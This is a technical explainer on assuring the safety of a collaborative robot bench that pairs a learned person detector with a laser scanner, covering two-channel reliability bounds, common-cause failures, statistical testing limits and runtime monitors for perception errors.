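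Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, address this loss for mobile robots. Their system works out the safe region for the circumstances while the robot runs, and can switch between several safe controllers. It kept the robot safe when they deliberately introduced faults and when the main controller was a network trained by imitation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex as the standard runtime layer for machines with learned components, because neither testing nor verification can guarantee that such a machine will meet only the situations its designers expected.

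Simplex works best when checking a result is much easier than producing it. A short program can confirm that a list is in order, even if the program that sorted it was complicated. Checking an arm's position and speed is also easy, but no short program can confirm that an image contains no people. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a guard for perception may itself need AI, and ask that it be different from the system it guards. Such a guard might catch many errors, but nobody could plausibly call it perfect, so assessors could no longer justify multiplying. If the monitor takes the worker's position from the network it is supposed to check, both fail when the network misses a worker, and nearly all of the network's misses end up in M.

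One way around this is to give the guard a simpler task. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to autonomous vehicles, aiming for verifiable collision avoidance even when the main obstacle detection fails. The scanner at the bench does a similar job, since it detects only whether something is there. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) goes further by letting the learned perception and the safety layer work together. An earlier design, Neural Simplex, passed limited information from the safe controller to the complex one to avoid unnecessary interventions.

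The two channels must be combined carefully. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Littlewood and Rushby explain that the computer that controlled the fuel pumping was producing correct commands but could not transmit them. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels independently, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored the unit's low-fuel alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

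The equivalent at the bench would be to let the network cancel a scanner stop when it sees only a trolley. This would save a lot of time, and it is the feature many companies want most. But if the network failed to detect a worker, it could also cancel the stop that would have protected them, so a single missed detection would defeat both channels.

A monitor can also do harm by correctly following a poor rule. In 1997, an American Airlines aircraft stalled and began rolling very fast. A monitor treated the high roll rate as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' displays.

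### What a machine-checked monitor proves

Mathematical proof is one way to justify a low value of pB. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) presents a safety monitor for collaborative robots, written in Lean 4, a programming language and proof checker. The proofs apply directly to the program that runs, so nobody has to show separately that the software matches a mathematical model.

The monitor receives the distance between person and robot, the robot's speed, the contact force, whether anyone is present, and whether there is an emergency signal. It compares the measurements with thresholds the user supplies, assigns one of four risk levels, and chooses an action.

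| Risk level | Example | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Nobody is present, or the person is far enough away | Continue |
| Warning | The person is inside the warning distance, or the arm is too fast | Reduce speed |
| Danger | The person is inside the stopping distance, or the contact force is too high | Protective stop |
| Emergency | The emergency signal is on | Emergency stop |

Rashid proves three main theorems, and Lean has checked them. The monitor never chooses an action that the safety policy forbids at the assessed risk level. It lets the robot continue without restriction only when the assessed risk is "safe". It always chooses the least restrictive action the policy permits. Rashid also proves that an additional violation can never lower the risk level.

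These theorems hold for every combination of inputs and thresholds, which testing could not establish. They are fairly modest, since they follow almost directly from a design that assigns one action to each risk level. They are useful to an assessor because they rule out a programming mistake in this part of the channel.

The proofs do not establish whether the monitor's inputs are accurate. The work does not cover acquiring data from real sensors, and Rashid has not yet connected the monitor to a physical robot. In one of the seven test scenarios, the input is "human absent", and the monitor correctly lets the robot continue. If the network at the bench supplied that input while the worker was kneeling behind the trolley, the monitor would let the arm move without violating any of the theorems.

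The thresholds are also the user's responsibility. If an integrator entered a stopping distance of 200 mm at a bench that needs 1,840 mm, a fully verified monitor would still stop the arm too late. The theorems also don't limit how long a decision may take, although any delay adds to the required distance. Littlewood and Rushby make the general point that a proof shows that a program meets its specification, while perfection also requires the specification to be right.

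### Nearly perfect channels

Years of operation without a failure are weaker evidence than they seem that B is perfect, because a channel that fails once in a billion demands would have the same record. Zhao and colleagues found that, under the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with an assessor's limited prior beliefs, even an infinite run of successes doesn't increase confidence in perfection.

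They therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection". A channel is quasi-perfect if its probability of failure on demand is no higher than some tiny figure, ε. If pB is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

P(both channels fail) ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB

When B is quasi-perfect, the pair fails no more often than ε. When B isn't, the calculation again assumes that it fails whenever A does. With pA at 0.01, pB at 0.001 and ε at one in ten million, the result is 0.0000101, 1% above the original product. Setting ε to zero gives Littlewood and Rushby's formula.

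Engineers can choose ε so that the channel will probably never fail during its working life. A reactor with two demands a year has 100 over 50 years, so an ε of 0.0001 gives a 99% chance of no failures. The bench would have 160,000 demands, assuming four approaches an hour, 2,000 working hours a year and a 20-year life. It would need an ε of about 0.00000006 for the same 99% chance, which is about 1,600 times smaller than the reactor's.

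The assessor's doubts can matter much more than ε. In one of the paper's examples, the assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 0.00001 and 95% confident that pB is below 0.01, but can say nothing about the remaining 5%. The bound on the average probability of failure is then about 0.05, because it must allow for a 5% chance that the system always fails. If the assessor can also rule out values of pA above 0.001 and pB above 0.1, the bound falls to about 0.000005. Evidence that rules out a very unreliable network can therefore lower the bound more than evidence that a good network is slightly better.

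Zhao and colleagues also calculate how much failure-free operation helps. The figures below are upper bounds on the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, with ε set to one in a million. They depend on how confident the assessor was, before any testing, that B was perfect.

| Demands without a failure | At least 22% likely to be perfect beforehand | At least 90% likely to be perfect beforehand |
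|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 4.7% |
| 100,000 | 74% | 2.5% |
| 10 million | 0.014% | 0.0001% |

The numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that testing adds little until there is a great deal of it, and that an assessor needs good reasons to trust the design beforehand. A single bench with 8,000 approaches a year would take 1,250 years to reach ten million. A manufacturer with 1,000 similar benches in service could reach that total in 15 months if it recorded what the scanner channel did on every approach. That record would support the design of the scanner and relay that all the benches share, but it would be much weaker evidence for the boundary at any one bench, which an integrator drew for a particular arm and tool.

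## Whether the two channels fail independently

Pairing the network with the scanner adds little safety if both fail on the same approaches. This can happen because they share a part, such as a power supply. Even if they share no parts, they can fail together because the people who built them found the same things difficult.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a voter takes the majority answer. The technique relies on separate programmers making unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) with 27 students, nine in Virginia and 18 in California. Each student wrote a program that read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from the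 same specification, which researchers had corrected during an earlier experiment. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared the answers with those of a well-tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the average program failed on seven inputs in 10,000. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times. They did so 1,255 times, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed together.

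Some pairs did far worse than others. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Californian program, though right 99.9% of the time overall, failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, they would have shared less than one failure on average. An engineer who paired them would have gained nothing over using the Virginia program alone.

Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. To test whether three points lie on a line, a program can check the angle at one of them, which is 0° if that point is at an end and 180° if it is in the middle. More than one student forgot the 180° case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame. When they asked the students which parts were hardest, the answers were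 surprisingly similar.

Programs can fail together even when their faults are different. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson explain that some joint failures came from seemingly unrelated faults, sometimes in quite different parts of the code, that the same inputs happened to trigger. They also cite a later study in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind these failures. People who design tests may overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

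The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had worked outside university for less than a year. But a NASA-led team later tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

A second or third version can still help a great deal. In the reply, Knight and Leveson give an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for a vote among three, a roughly 17-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once in a million inputs, nearly 40 times less often than it did. These are averages, and some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

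### Why hard cases coincide

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains such results with a model that Eckhardt and Lee proposed in 1985 and Littlewood and Miller extended in 1989. The model assumes that some demands are harder than others. At the bench, a demand is an approach that requires the arm to stop.

Let θA(x) be the probability that a channel developed by method A fails on demand x, and θB(x) the same for method B. If the developers work separately, the probability that both channels fail on that particular demand is θA(x) × θB(x). Nobody knows which demand will come next, so the overall probability is an average across all of them:

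P(both fail) = pfdA × pfdB + Cov(θA, θB)

Here pfdA and pfdB are the channels' average probabilities of failure on demand. The covariance, Cov, is positive if demands that are hard for one channel also tend to be hard for the other.

Suppose 90% of approaches to the bench are easy, and each channel misses 0.1% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each channel misses 10% of those. Then

pfdA = pfdB = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109

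P(both fail) = 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1² ≈ 0.0010

Each channel misses 1.09% of approaches, and both miss the same person in about 0.1%. If the channels failed independently, both would miss in about 0.012% of approaches, so joint failures are more than eight times as common as independence would predict. When one channel misses someone, the other's chance of missing them rises from 1.09% to 9.2%, probably because the approach was hard to detect.

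Covariance can also be negative. Suppose 10% of approaches are hard only for the network, such as when a worker crouches in an unfamiliar posture, and a different 10% are hard only for the scanner, such as when a worker leans over its beam. With the same miss rates as before, each channel still misses 1.09% of approaches, but both fail together in only 0.002%, less than a fifth of the product of their overall miss rates. An engineer who pairs a network with a scanner hopes for something like this. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming it in a real application, so the engineer needs evidence from the actual pair.

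### The bench, part by part

Engineers can look for physical links by following each channel from its sensor to the motor and asking how each part would affect the other channel if it broke, drifted or had the wrong settings. The table gives the answers for the bench, where either the network or the scanner can stop the arm.

| Part | What could defeat both channels | What to separate | What they may share |
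|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The network relies on the scanner's measurements | Each channel has its own sensor | Scanner data, if the network can detect people without it |
| Lens and lighting | Oil mist coats the camera lenses and the scanner's window | Positions, with a dirt check on each that stops the arm | Room lighting, since the scanner uses its own laser |
| Mounting and calibration | A trolley knocks the post that holds both | Posts, and the checks after a knock | Reference marks on the floor, if two people measure them |
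| Power supply | A voltage surge damages both | Circuits, each with surge protection | The mains supply, if losing it stops the arm |
| Computer | A frozen computer keeps reporting that the area is clear | The scanner's logic, which runs on the safety relay | A screen that displays the state of both |
| Data network | A stop message arrives late or not at all | The scanner's stop signal, on its own wires | Cables or a wireless link, if a lost or late message stops the arm |
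| Clock | A stopped clock makes old readings look new | The timer that detects stale readings | Time stamps for records |
| Final contactors | A short circuit welds both contactors | The signals that open them | The contactors, if they are in series and the relay monitors them |
| Assumption about where people walk | A new short cut avoids both detection zones | The people who check the assumption | A cautious walking speed |

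The sensor row includes any software that processes the readings before the channels divide. Littlewood and Rushby cite a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, as a reminder that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse system. The accident was caused by a poor method of removing spikes from measurements of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The equivalent at the bench would be one program that cleaned up the scanner's readings for both the safety relay and the network.

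Channels can safely share a data link if the messages carry their own protection. In the humanoid cell at Siemens, Ding and colleagues send the stop command over an ordinary wireless network, using a safety protocol that numbers the messages, adds a checksum and sets a time limit. If communication fails, the robot is meant to stand still. The weak point is at the receiving end. The software that handles the command runs on the same onboard computer as the walking controller, and that computer has no safety rating. If that computer froze, a correctly delivered message might have no effect.

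Giving each channel its own pair of contactors instead of a shared pair would remove very little risk, because monitored contactors very rarely fail dangerously in the Siemens emergency stop calculation. The wiring matters more, because the scanner must be able to open the contactors even if the network's computer is signalling that the arm may run.

The two channels' assumptions about where people walk are the hardest to make independent, because the same risk assessment usually determines where the cameras point and where the scanner's boundary runs. If the company opens a door behind the bench and one approach in 1,000 then comes from a direction neither channel covers, that gap alone raises the shared-failure term C in the bound C + pA × pB to 0.001. Retraining the network would then hardly reduce the total.

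Engineers can also create a shared gap while trying to reduce false stops. If a trolley usually stands inside the scanner's field, they might exclude that area so the arm can run. A worker who kneels behind the trolley is then outside the scanner's field and hidden from the cameras.

Keeping the development teams apart can also let mistakes in the requirements go unnoticed. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separately written software versions for its 777 because this would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps to catch such mistakes. The integrator has the same reason to let the camera and scanner specialists talk to each other, particularly about how people use the space.

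### What the common-cause checklist scores

ISO 13849-1 handles common-cause failures with a checklist. Designers score their own protective measures, and redundant channels need at least 65 points out of 100. Festo's *Safety engineering guidelines* give 15 points for separating the signal paths, 20 for diversity, and 15 for protection against excess voltage, pressure and the like. The other 50 points cover well-tried components, failure analysis, training, and resistance to interference and conditions such as heat and vibration. Two identical channels can therefore pass with 80 points, even though they earn none for diversity.

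IEC 62061 includes common-cause failures in its calculation as the share of one channel's dangerous failures that also disable the other. The Siemens calculation that Ding and colleagues cite sets this share at a conservative 10%. ISO's 2026 technical report on calculating failure rates under ISO 13849-1 also uses a common-cause factor.

The common-cause factor, the share of failures that disable both channels at once, can largely determine how often both channels fail. Suppose two identical channels each have one dangerous failure per million hours, a tenth of those failures have a common cause, and faults stay hidden until a yearly test. Separate faults would then disable both channels about 0.007 times per million hours, and common causes would do so 0.1 times. Testing ten times as often would reduce the total by only 6%, while halving the common-cause factor would nearly halve it.

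Neither method covers cases where the network misses a worker even though no component has failed. The checklist gives 20 points for using different technologies, but designers can claim them without testing whether the channels miss the same people. Festo's examples of diversity include a programmable channel beside a hard-wired one, and components from different manufacturers. The network and the scanner would easily earn the points. Two networks from different suppliers might earn them as well, even if both were trained on the same images.

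The 10% would also be a poor guess for how often misses coincide. In the example with easy and hard approaches, one channel also missed about 9% of the approaches the other missed, but this is close to 10% only because of the numbers chosen. For the Virginia program and its Californian partner, the figure was 100%.

### Two networks, or a network and a scanner

Egawa and Mariani list ways to make redundant AI channels more diverse, including different teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors, but give no figures for how much each one helps. Knight and Leveson's results suggest that different teams are not enough, since about half of the faults they found involved two or more programs. Different sensors seem more promising at the bench, because they change which approaches are hard to detect.

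The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with many versions of a program now that large language models have cut the cost of writing them. Extra versions improve reliability only if they fail on different inputs, and programs written by the same language model may well share mistakes.

Another inexpensive option is to run one network on slightly different inputs, such as images from two neighbouring cameras. Littlewood and colleagues describe a test of this idea on the programs from the Knight and Leveson experiment. After a failure, the testers changed the input slightly and ran the program again. The chance that it failed again ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on the fault. A network's chance of recovering would probably also depend on the fault. If the network missed a worker because of a reflection in one lens, it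 might well detect them in the neighbouring camera's image, but a second image would probably not help it detect a kneeling worker if its training data contained none.

Engineers have to measure how often both channels miss the same hazard. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) say in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems* that research has found no simple way to set an upper limit on the correlation between two channels, so assessors need to evaluate the pair as a whole.

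Suppose the integrator stages 10,000 approaches in a bench test and two networks each miss 100 of them. If their failures were independent, both networks would be expected to miss the same approach only once. If both miss the same 40, the pair misses 0.4% of approaches, so adding the second network has prevented 60% of the first network's misses instead of 99%.

Replacing the second network with a less reliable detector could make the pair fail less often, if the new detector's misses are independent of the cameras' misses. Suppose the integrator instead uses a pressure-sensitive mat that covers only part of the floor and misses one approach in five. If the misses are independent, the pair fails in 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.2% of approaches, half as often as the two networks. If the mat missed half of all approaches, however, the pair would fail more often than the two networks.

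The same reasoning favours the scanner as a partner for the network. The scanner measures distance with its own light and doesn't depend on training images, so an unusual posture or a new style of jacket should affect it less. However, Littlewood and colleagues argue in their 2001 review that using different physical principles reduces shared failures of sensors and transmission but doesn't rule out design faults that affect the processing in both channels. The network and the scanner are probably much more diverse than two networks would be, but how much to rely on that diversity depends on how each performed in the same staged approaches.

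Recording each channel's result separately in these tests can tighten the estimate of how often both fail together. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples from 2000, an assessor already knows that the channels fail once in 1,000 and once in 2,000 demands, but not how often they fail together. The pair then handles 10,000 demands without a joint failure. From that result alone, the assessor can be 95% sure that the joint failure rate is below about 0.00029. If they also know that one channel failed ten times and the other five times, always on different demands, the limit falls to 0.00018.

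### The backup that Uber switched off

Two channels with separate sensors, computers and power supplies offer no redundancy if somebody has switched one of them off. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Uber's system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it didn't predict that she would walk in front of the car.

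The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it not to brake during the first second of an emergency because of concerns about false alarms. The human operator was supposed to take over, but had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked up only about a second before the car hit the woman.

The Volvo also had a factory-fitted system that could detect pedestrians and brake automatically. Uber's test vehicles switched it off whenever Uber's own system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because both used radars on the same frequencies, so each might misinterpret the other's signals, and because the brake module could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's if both sent them.

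Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman moved. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensor performance, so the real system might have done worse, but it would have had a chance to brake. Uber had also removed a human safeguard about five months before the crash by cutting the operators in each car from two to one.

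Uber resolved the technical conflict by changing the frequency of its radars and working with Volvo on rules for which braking command takes priority. When road tests resumed in December 2018, both systems ran together and each car again carried two people.

At the bench, the priority problem should not arise, because either channel can stop the arm and neither can cancel the other's stop. The channels could still interfere, for instance if the integrator adds depth cameras whose infrared light disturbs the scanner. Production staff might also want to mute the scanner because it causes more false stops than the network. If they did, the pair would miss people as often as the network does alone, even if earlier tests had shown that the two channels rarely miss the same people. To prevent this, the integrator can wire the safety relay so that the arm cannot start while the scanner is muted.

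## Whether learned perception can be shown to be reliable enough

Keeping the scanner on preserves both channels, but an engineer who wants to count the network towards safety also needs to know how often it misses people. Developers usually report a score on a standard set of test images, which helps them choose between networks but isn't the figure a safety case needs.

### Misses per image, per approach and per hour

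Suppose two networks at the bench each miss the worker in 1% of test images, so they get the same score. The first misses isolated images at random, so at 30 images a second it still detects the worker almost at once on every approach. The second works perfectly on 99 approaches but misses every image of the hundredth, when the worker kneels. At four approaches an hour, the second network misses somebody for an entire approach about once every 25 hours, while the first practically never does.

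To get from images to hours, engineers have to find the miss rate per approach and multiply it by the number of approaches an hour. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through the first step for an aircraft system that looks for No Entry signs while the aircraft taxis. The safety assessment allows it to miss a sign in at most two out of 10,000 taxi operations. It has 12 images in which to find the sign, and needs to detect it in at least six. If the network misses a fraction p of images, and the misses are independent, then

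P(missed sign) = the sum, for i from 7 to 12, of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. With p at 0.1, the result is 0.00005, a quarter of what the assessment allows. A network that misses one image in ten therefore seems good enough.

But Pai acknowledges that successive images of the same sign are not independent. If a sign that is hard to detect in one image is equally hard to detect in the other 11, the system misses one sign in ten, 2,000 times as many as it would if the images were independent. Pai therefore uses the formula only to set a requirement for the network, and says that engineers can't use it to verify that the finished system is safe.

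The second step depends on how often people or vehicles get into danger. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses a misperception rate of 0.23 and assumes that a car meets a critical situation every 500 m, which is 80 an hour at 40 km/h. If misperceptions are as common in these situations as elsewhere, the car misperceives more than 18 of them an hour.

A benchmark score is even further from what a safety case needs. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives a mean average precision of about 63% for the leading detector on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The score averages over many kinds of object, and it falls when the detector draws a box slightly in the wrong place, an error that would matter little to a robot that has to stop. It therefore doesn't mean that the detector misses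 37% of people. Recall, the share of labelled people that a detector finds, is more relevant. But it leaves out anyone the labellers couldn't see, so a worker completely hidden behind the trolley wouldn't count as a miss.

### Missing a person when nothing has broken

A manufacturer's PFH mainly covers failing parts, so it leaves out what a network misses while running correctly. Car engineers have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise without a fault, including those from the limits of sensors and machine learning (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026, *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*).

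Aviation also treats the two problems separately. According to Pai, its engineers set numerical failure targets for hardware but rely on a rigorous development process for software. A conventional fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident to its possible causes, therefore leaves out software errors. Pai adds the network's insufficient performance to the tree as an event with its own probability, and defends this as a deliberate departure from normal practice.

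Pai defines that probability as the combined probability of all the inputs the network gets wrong, so the same network has different failure rates in different places. Suppose it misses half of all kneeling workers and nobody else. It then misses the worker in 0.5% of approaches at a bench where people kneel in 1% of approaches, and in 5% at a bench where they kneel in 10%.

Hardware faults can be a negligible part of the total failure rate. If a person approaches the robot four times an hour, a network that misses one approach in 1,000 would fail about 27,000 times as often as electronics with the failure rate certified for Sonair's ultrasonic sensor.

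### Three million hours without a failure

The direct way to establish the miss rate is to test the network on many approaches. If it misses a fraction p of them and the approaches are independent, it has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of getting through n approaches without a miss. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

The same rule works for hours. After T hours without a dangerous failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/T per hour. The limit for PL d is one dangerous failure per million hours, so they need three million hours without one. About 340 robots running day and night would take a year to accumulate them. If each robot worked only 2,000 hours a year, 1,500 would be needed.

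By this rule, five hours without a reported injury in the South Korean motor cell show only that injuries happen there less often than about once every 1.7 hours.

At a bench with 8,000 approaches a year, the test would take the following times.

| Claim | Approaches needed without a miss | Time at one bench |
|---|---|---|
| Misses fewer than one approach in 100 | 300 | Two weeks |
| Fewer than one in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4½ months |
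| Fewer than one in 10,000 | 30,000 | Nearly 4 years |
| Fewer than one in four million (PL d at four approaches an hour) | 12 million | 1,500 years |

Even staged at one a minute, 12 million approaches would take nearly 23 years. Car makers face a similar problem. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, cite an estimate that validating a function such as motorway driving could take 6.62 billion kilometres.

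The test is also hard to pass. Even a network ten times better than the PL d limit has about a one in four chance of a failure during the three million hours. After one failure, the engineers would need about 4.7 million hours in total to support the same claim, if they leave the network unchanged. Some assessors would be stricter. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calculates how much failure-free operation cautious assessors need to regain the confidence they lost after one failure, and under one of its four theorems no finite amount is enough.

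These figures are a serious obstacle to using the network as the whole safety function at PL d. They are much less of a problem when engineers pair it with a simple channel, because the calculation then only requires a miss rate of one in 100 or one in 1,000. An integrator could test within months whether the network achieves that rate.

### Whether the test resembles the workplace

The 3/n rule assumes that the test approaches are a random sample of those the network will meet. In *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) argue that image collections almost never meet this condition. The people who build them choose categories and then gather whatever images are convenient for each, which may include too many sunny days or too many people posing for the camera. Adding more images of the same sort doesn't help. Goldman and Tsotsos cite classifiers that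 did much worse on new test images than on the originals, even though researchers had gathered both in the same way.

They allow one exception that suits a factory. If a hospital keeps all its X-rays for a year, and they change little from year to year, the collection can serve as a random sample for that hospital. An integrator could likewise record every approach to the bench for several months. Someone would still have to find the approaches that the network missed. The scanner's log would show most of them, but not those where a worker leaned over the beam.

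Video makes it easy to overestimate the size of a sample. Pai calculates how many images engineers need to be almost certain that a measured miss rate is within 1.2 percentage points of the true one:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the tolerance, 0.012, and δ is the accepted chance that the estimate is off by more than that, 0.001. The formula gives 26,393 images, and halving the tolerance would quadruple that number. A camera at the bench takes that many in 15 minutes, but the formula requires independent images, and 15 minutes of video might contain only one approach.

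Some engineers would rather look for known weaknesses than rely on a huge test. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) starts from a list of things that go wrong with AI systems, such as inaccurate labels or poor performance in fog. For each item, it sets a requirement that developers either meet or don't, and it illustrates this with a driverless regional train. At the bench, a requirement might be that the network detects workers kneeling at 20 marked positions under every lighting setting. This is a sensible way to find mistakes that random testing would take years to find. But it produces no failure rate, so it can't replace the 12 million approaches if an assessor insists on having one.

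### When the scene or the network changes

Data drift can quickly invalidate even a perfect record. Suppose the network has detected people in 12 million approaches without a miss, and the company then introduces a reflective apron, worn in one approach out of 1,000. If the network misses 10% of people wearing it, the overall miss rate rises to at least one in 10,000, which is 400 times the limit for PL d.

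Pooling data from many robots can hide a local problem. If 340 robots each run for a year without a failure, the average failure rate is probably below one per million hours. But each robot's record shows only that it fails less than once every 2,900 hours or so. A robot at a bench with an awkwardly placed pillar could fail far more often than the average.

Retraining is a bigger problem, because each version needs fresh evidence. If the developers released a version every three months, they would need nearly 1,400 robots running day and night to gather it in time. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026) found that car companies already struggle with this. The 16 automotive perception specialists interviewed described software updates that outpaced testing and new sensors whose specifications never reached the test documents. A factory robot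 changes less often than a car, but it probably has a smaller team to retest it.

Developers can reuse some of their evidence by testing a new version of the network on the recordings of people approaching the robot that they made for the old version, which takes hours instead of years. This works as long as the cameras and the workplace are the same and nobody has used those recordings for training. Once developers retrain a network on the approaches it missed, a better score on those approaches is weak evidence that it will detect new ones.

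### How often detectors miss people

Published experiments report miss rates far above one in 1,000, though few of them resemble a factory bench. The most useful recent one, Taiwo and Ekechi's *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026), counts both individual misses and missed dangerous events. It used video of pedestrians from raised outdoor cameras and placed imaginary stationary robots across the scene. YOLOv8, a widely used detector, located the people, and a simple rule stopped a robot if anyone seemed to be within 0.5 m of it. A dangerous event was an unbroken period in which a person was actually that close, and it counted as missed if the robot never stopped during it.

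| | Street scene | Hotel scene |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled people whom the detector found | 43% | 26% |
| Dangerous moments missed | 57% | 78% |
| Dangerous events missed | 45% (806 of 1,778) | 71% (1,764 of 2,470) |
| Stopping decisions that were justified | 65% | 64% |
| Dangerous events missed with a safety margin | 29% | 54% |
| Stopping decisions justified with the margin | 27% | 20% |

Having several chances to detect a person helped less than one might hope, because the events were short, averaging fewer than three samples each, and the detector often missed the same person repeatedly. The safety margin made the robots stop further away when the person's position was uncertain. This prevented many misses, but most stops with the margin in place were unnecessary.

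In the street scene, more than half of the missed dangerous moments occurred because the system had no position for the person, and the rest because it had the wrong one. The typical position error was 0.59 m with the best method. If the bench's cameras were no better and the integrator allowed for twice that error, the boundary would move out by nearly 1.2 m, using up most of the floor space that a smarter sensor might save.

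Better training would probably improve these results considerably. Taiwo and Ekechi used the detector as supplied, without training it on views from above, and they say one trained on such views would perform differently. In a small trial with a camera looking almost straight down, the detector found only 9% of people. The cameras at the bench also hang overhead, so a good score on ordinary photographs would be weak evidence that a detector is reliable there.

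Two experiments are closer to industrial use. *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR* (2026) adapted several detectors to a laser sensor above an industrial crane's workspace. Few laser points land on a person, and their density varies with distance and angle, so the paper reports results separately for different distances. An integrator needs this breakdown because an average could hide poor detection at the distance where the arm has to begin stopping.

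*Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (2025) tested a simpler idea for factory vehicles. A projector draws a line of light on the floor, and a camera looks for breaks in it. The system missed objects in fewer than 5% of trials, mostly outside the region where it worked best. The objects, which included shoes, body parts and tools, were about 50 cm from the robot under standard laboratory lighting. That is a good result for a warning device, but a protective stop that missed even 1% of approaches would fail every 25 hours at the bench.

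There is less evidence on the kneeling worker in a winter jacket. Neither the pedestrian study nor the light-line test gives separate miss rates for different postures or clothes. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a detector trained in summer and then used on people in winter clothing, and suggest that detecting faces instead of whole bodies might help. Face detection wouldn't help when a worker's back is to the camera. An older analysis of detector errors found that small size and occlusion (something blocking the view) were the main causes. An integrator will have to measure the effect of these conditions in bench tests, with enough approaches in each condition to give a meaningful miss rate. Showing a miss rate below one in 1,000 for kneeling workers alone takes 3,000 kneeling approaches.

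### Monitors that look for likely mistakes

Since testing can't rule out misses, developers often add a runtime monitor, like the one in TR 5469's back-up architecture, to detect when the network is likely to be wrong. Monitors use several kinds of evidence.

| What the monitor checks | Warning sign at the bench | A miss it could overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the input | The image looks unlike the training images | A half-hidden worker in a familiar scene |
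| The network's uncertainty | Scores near the threshold, or disagreement between versions of the network | A confident mistake |
| Consistency over time | A worker disappears halfway across the floor | A worker the network never detected |
| Agreement with another sensor | The scanner detects something where the network detects nothing | A worker hidden from both |

Ferreira and colleagues would judge a monitor by how many wrong outputs it catches. They warn against the popular practice of checking for unfamiliar inputs if it treats unfamiliarity as a sign of error. A new poster on the wall may be unfamiliar but harmless, and the system may fail to detect a worker partly behind a trolley even when the input looks familiar.

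*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) presents a monitor from Germany's Fraunhofer research institutes that tries to predict a detector's misses. It compares two descriptions of the same image, one from inside the YOLOv8 detector and one from DINO, a general-purpose vision network trained on unlabelled images. A small additional network converts each description into a list of 64 numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in 64-dimensional space. This network is trained on COCO photographs to make the arrows point the same way when the detector has found everybody and in different directions when it has missed somebody. The monitor rejects the image if the angle between the arrows is too large.

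Zimmermann and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor would wrongly reject 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone. The detector found 64.3% of the people in the test photographs without the monitor, and 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted. Three methods based on novelty barely helped, with figures of 65.1% to 65.5%, which supports the warning from Ferreira and colleagues.

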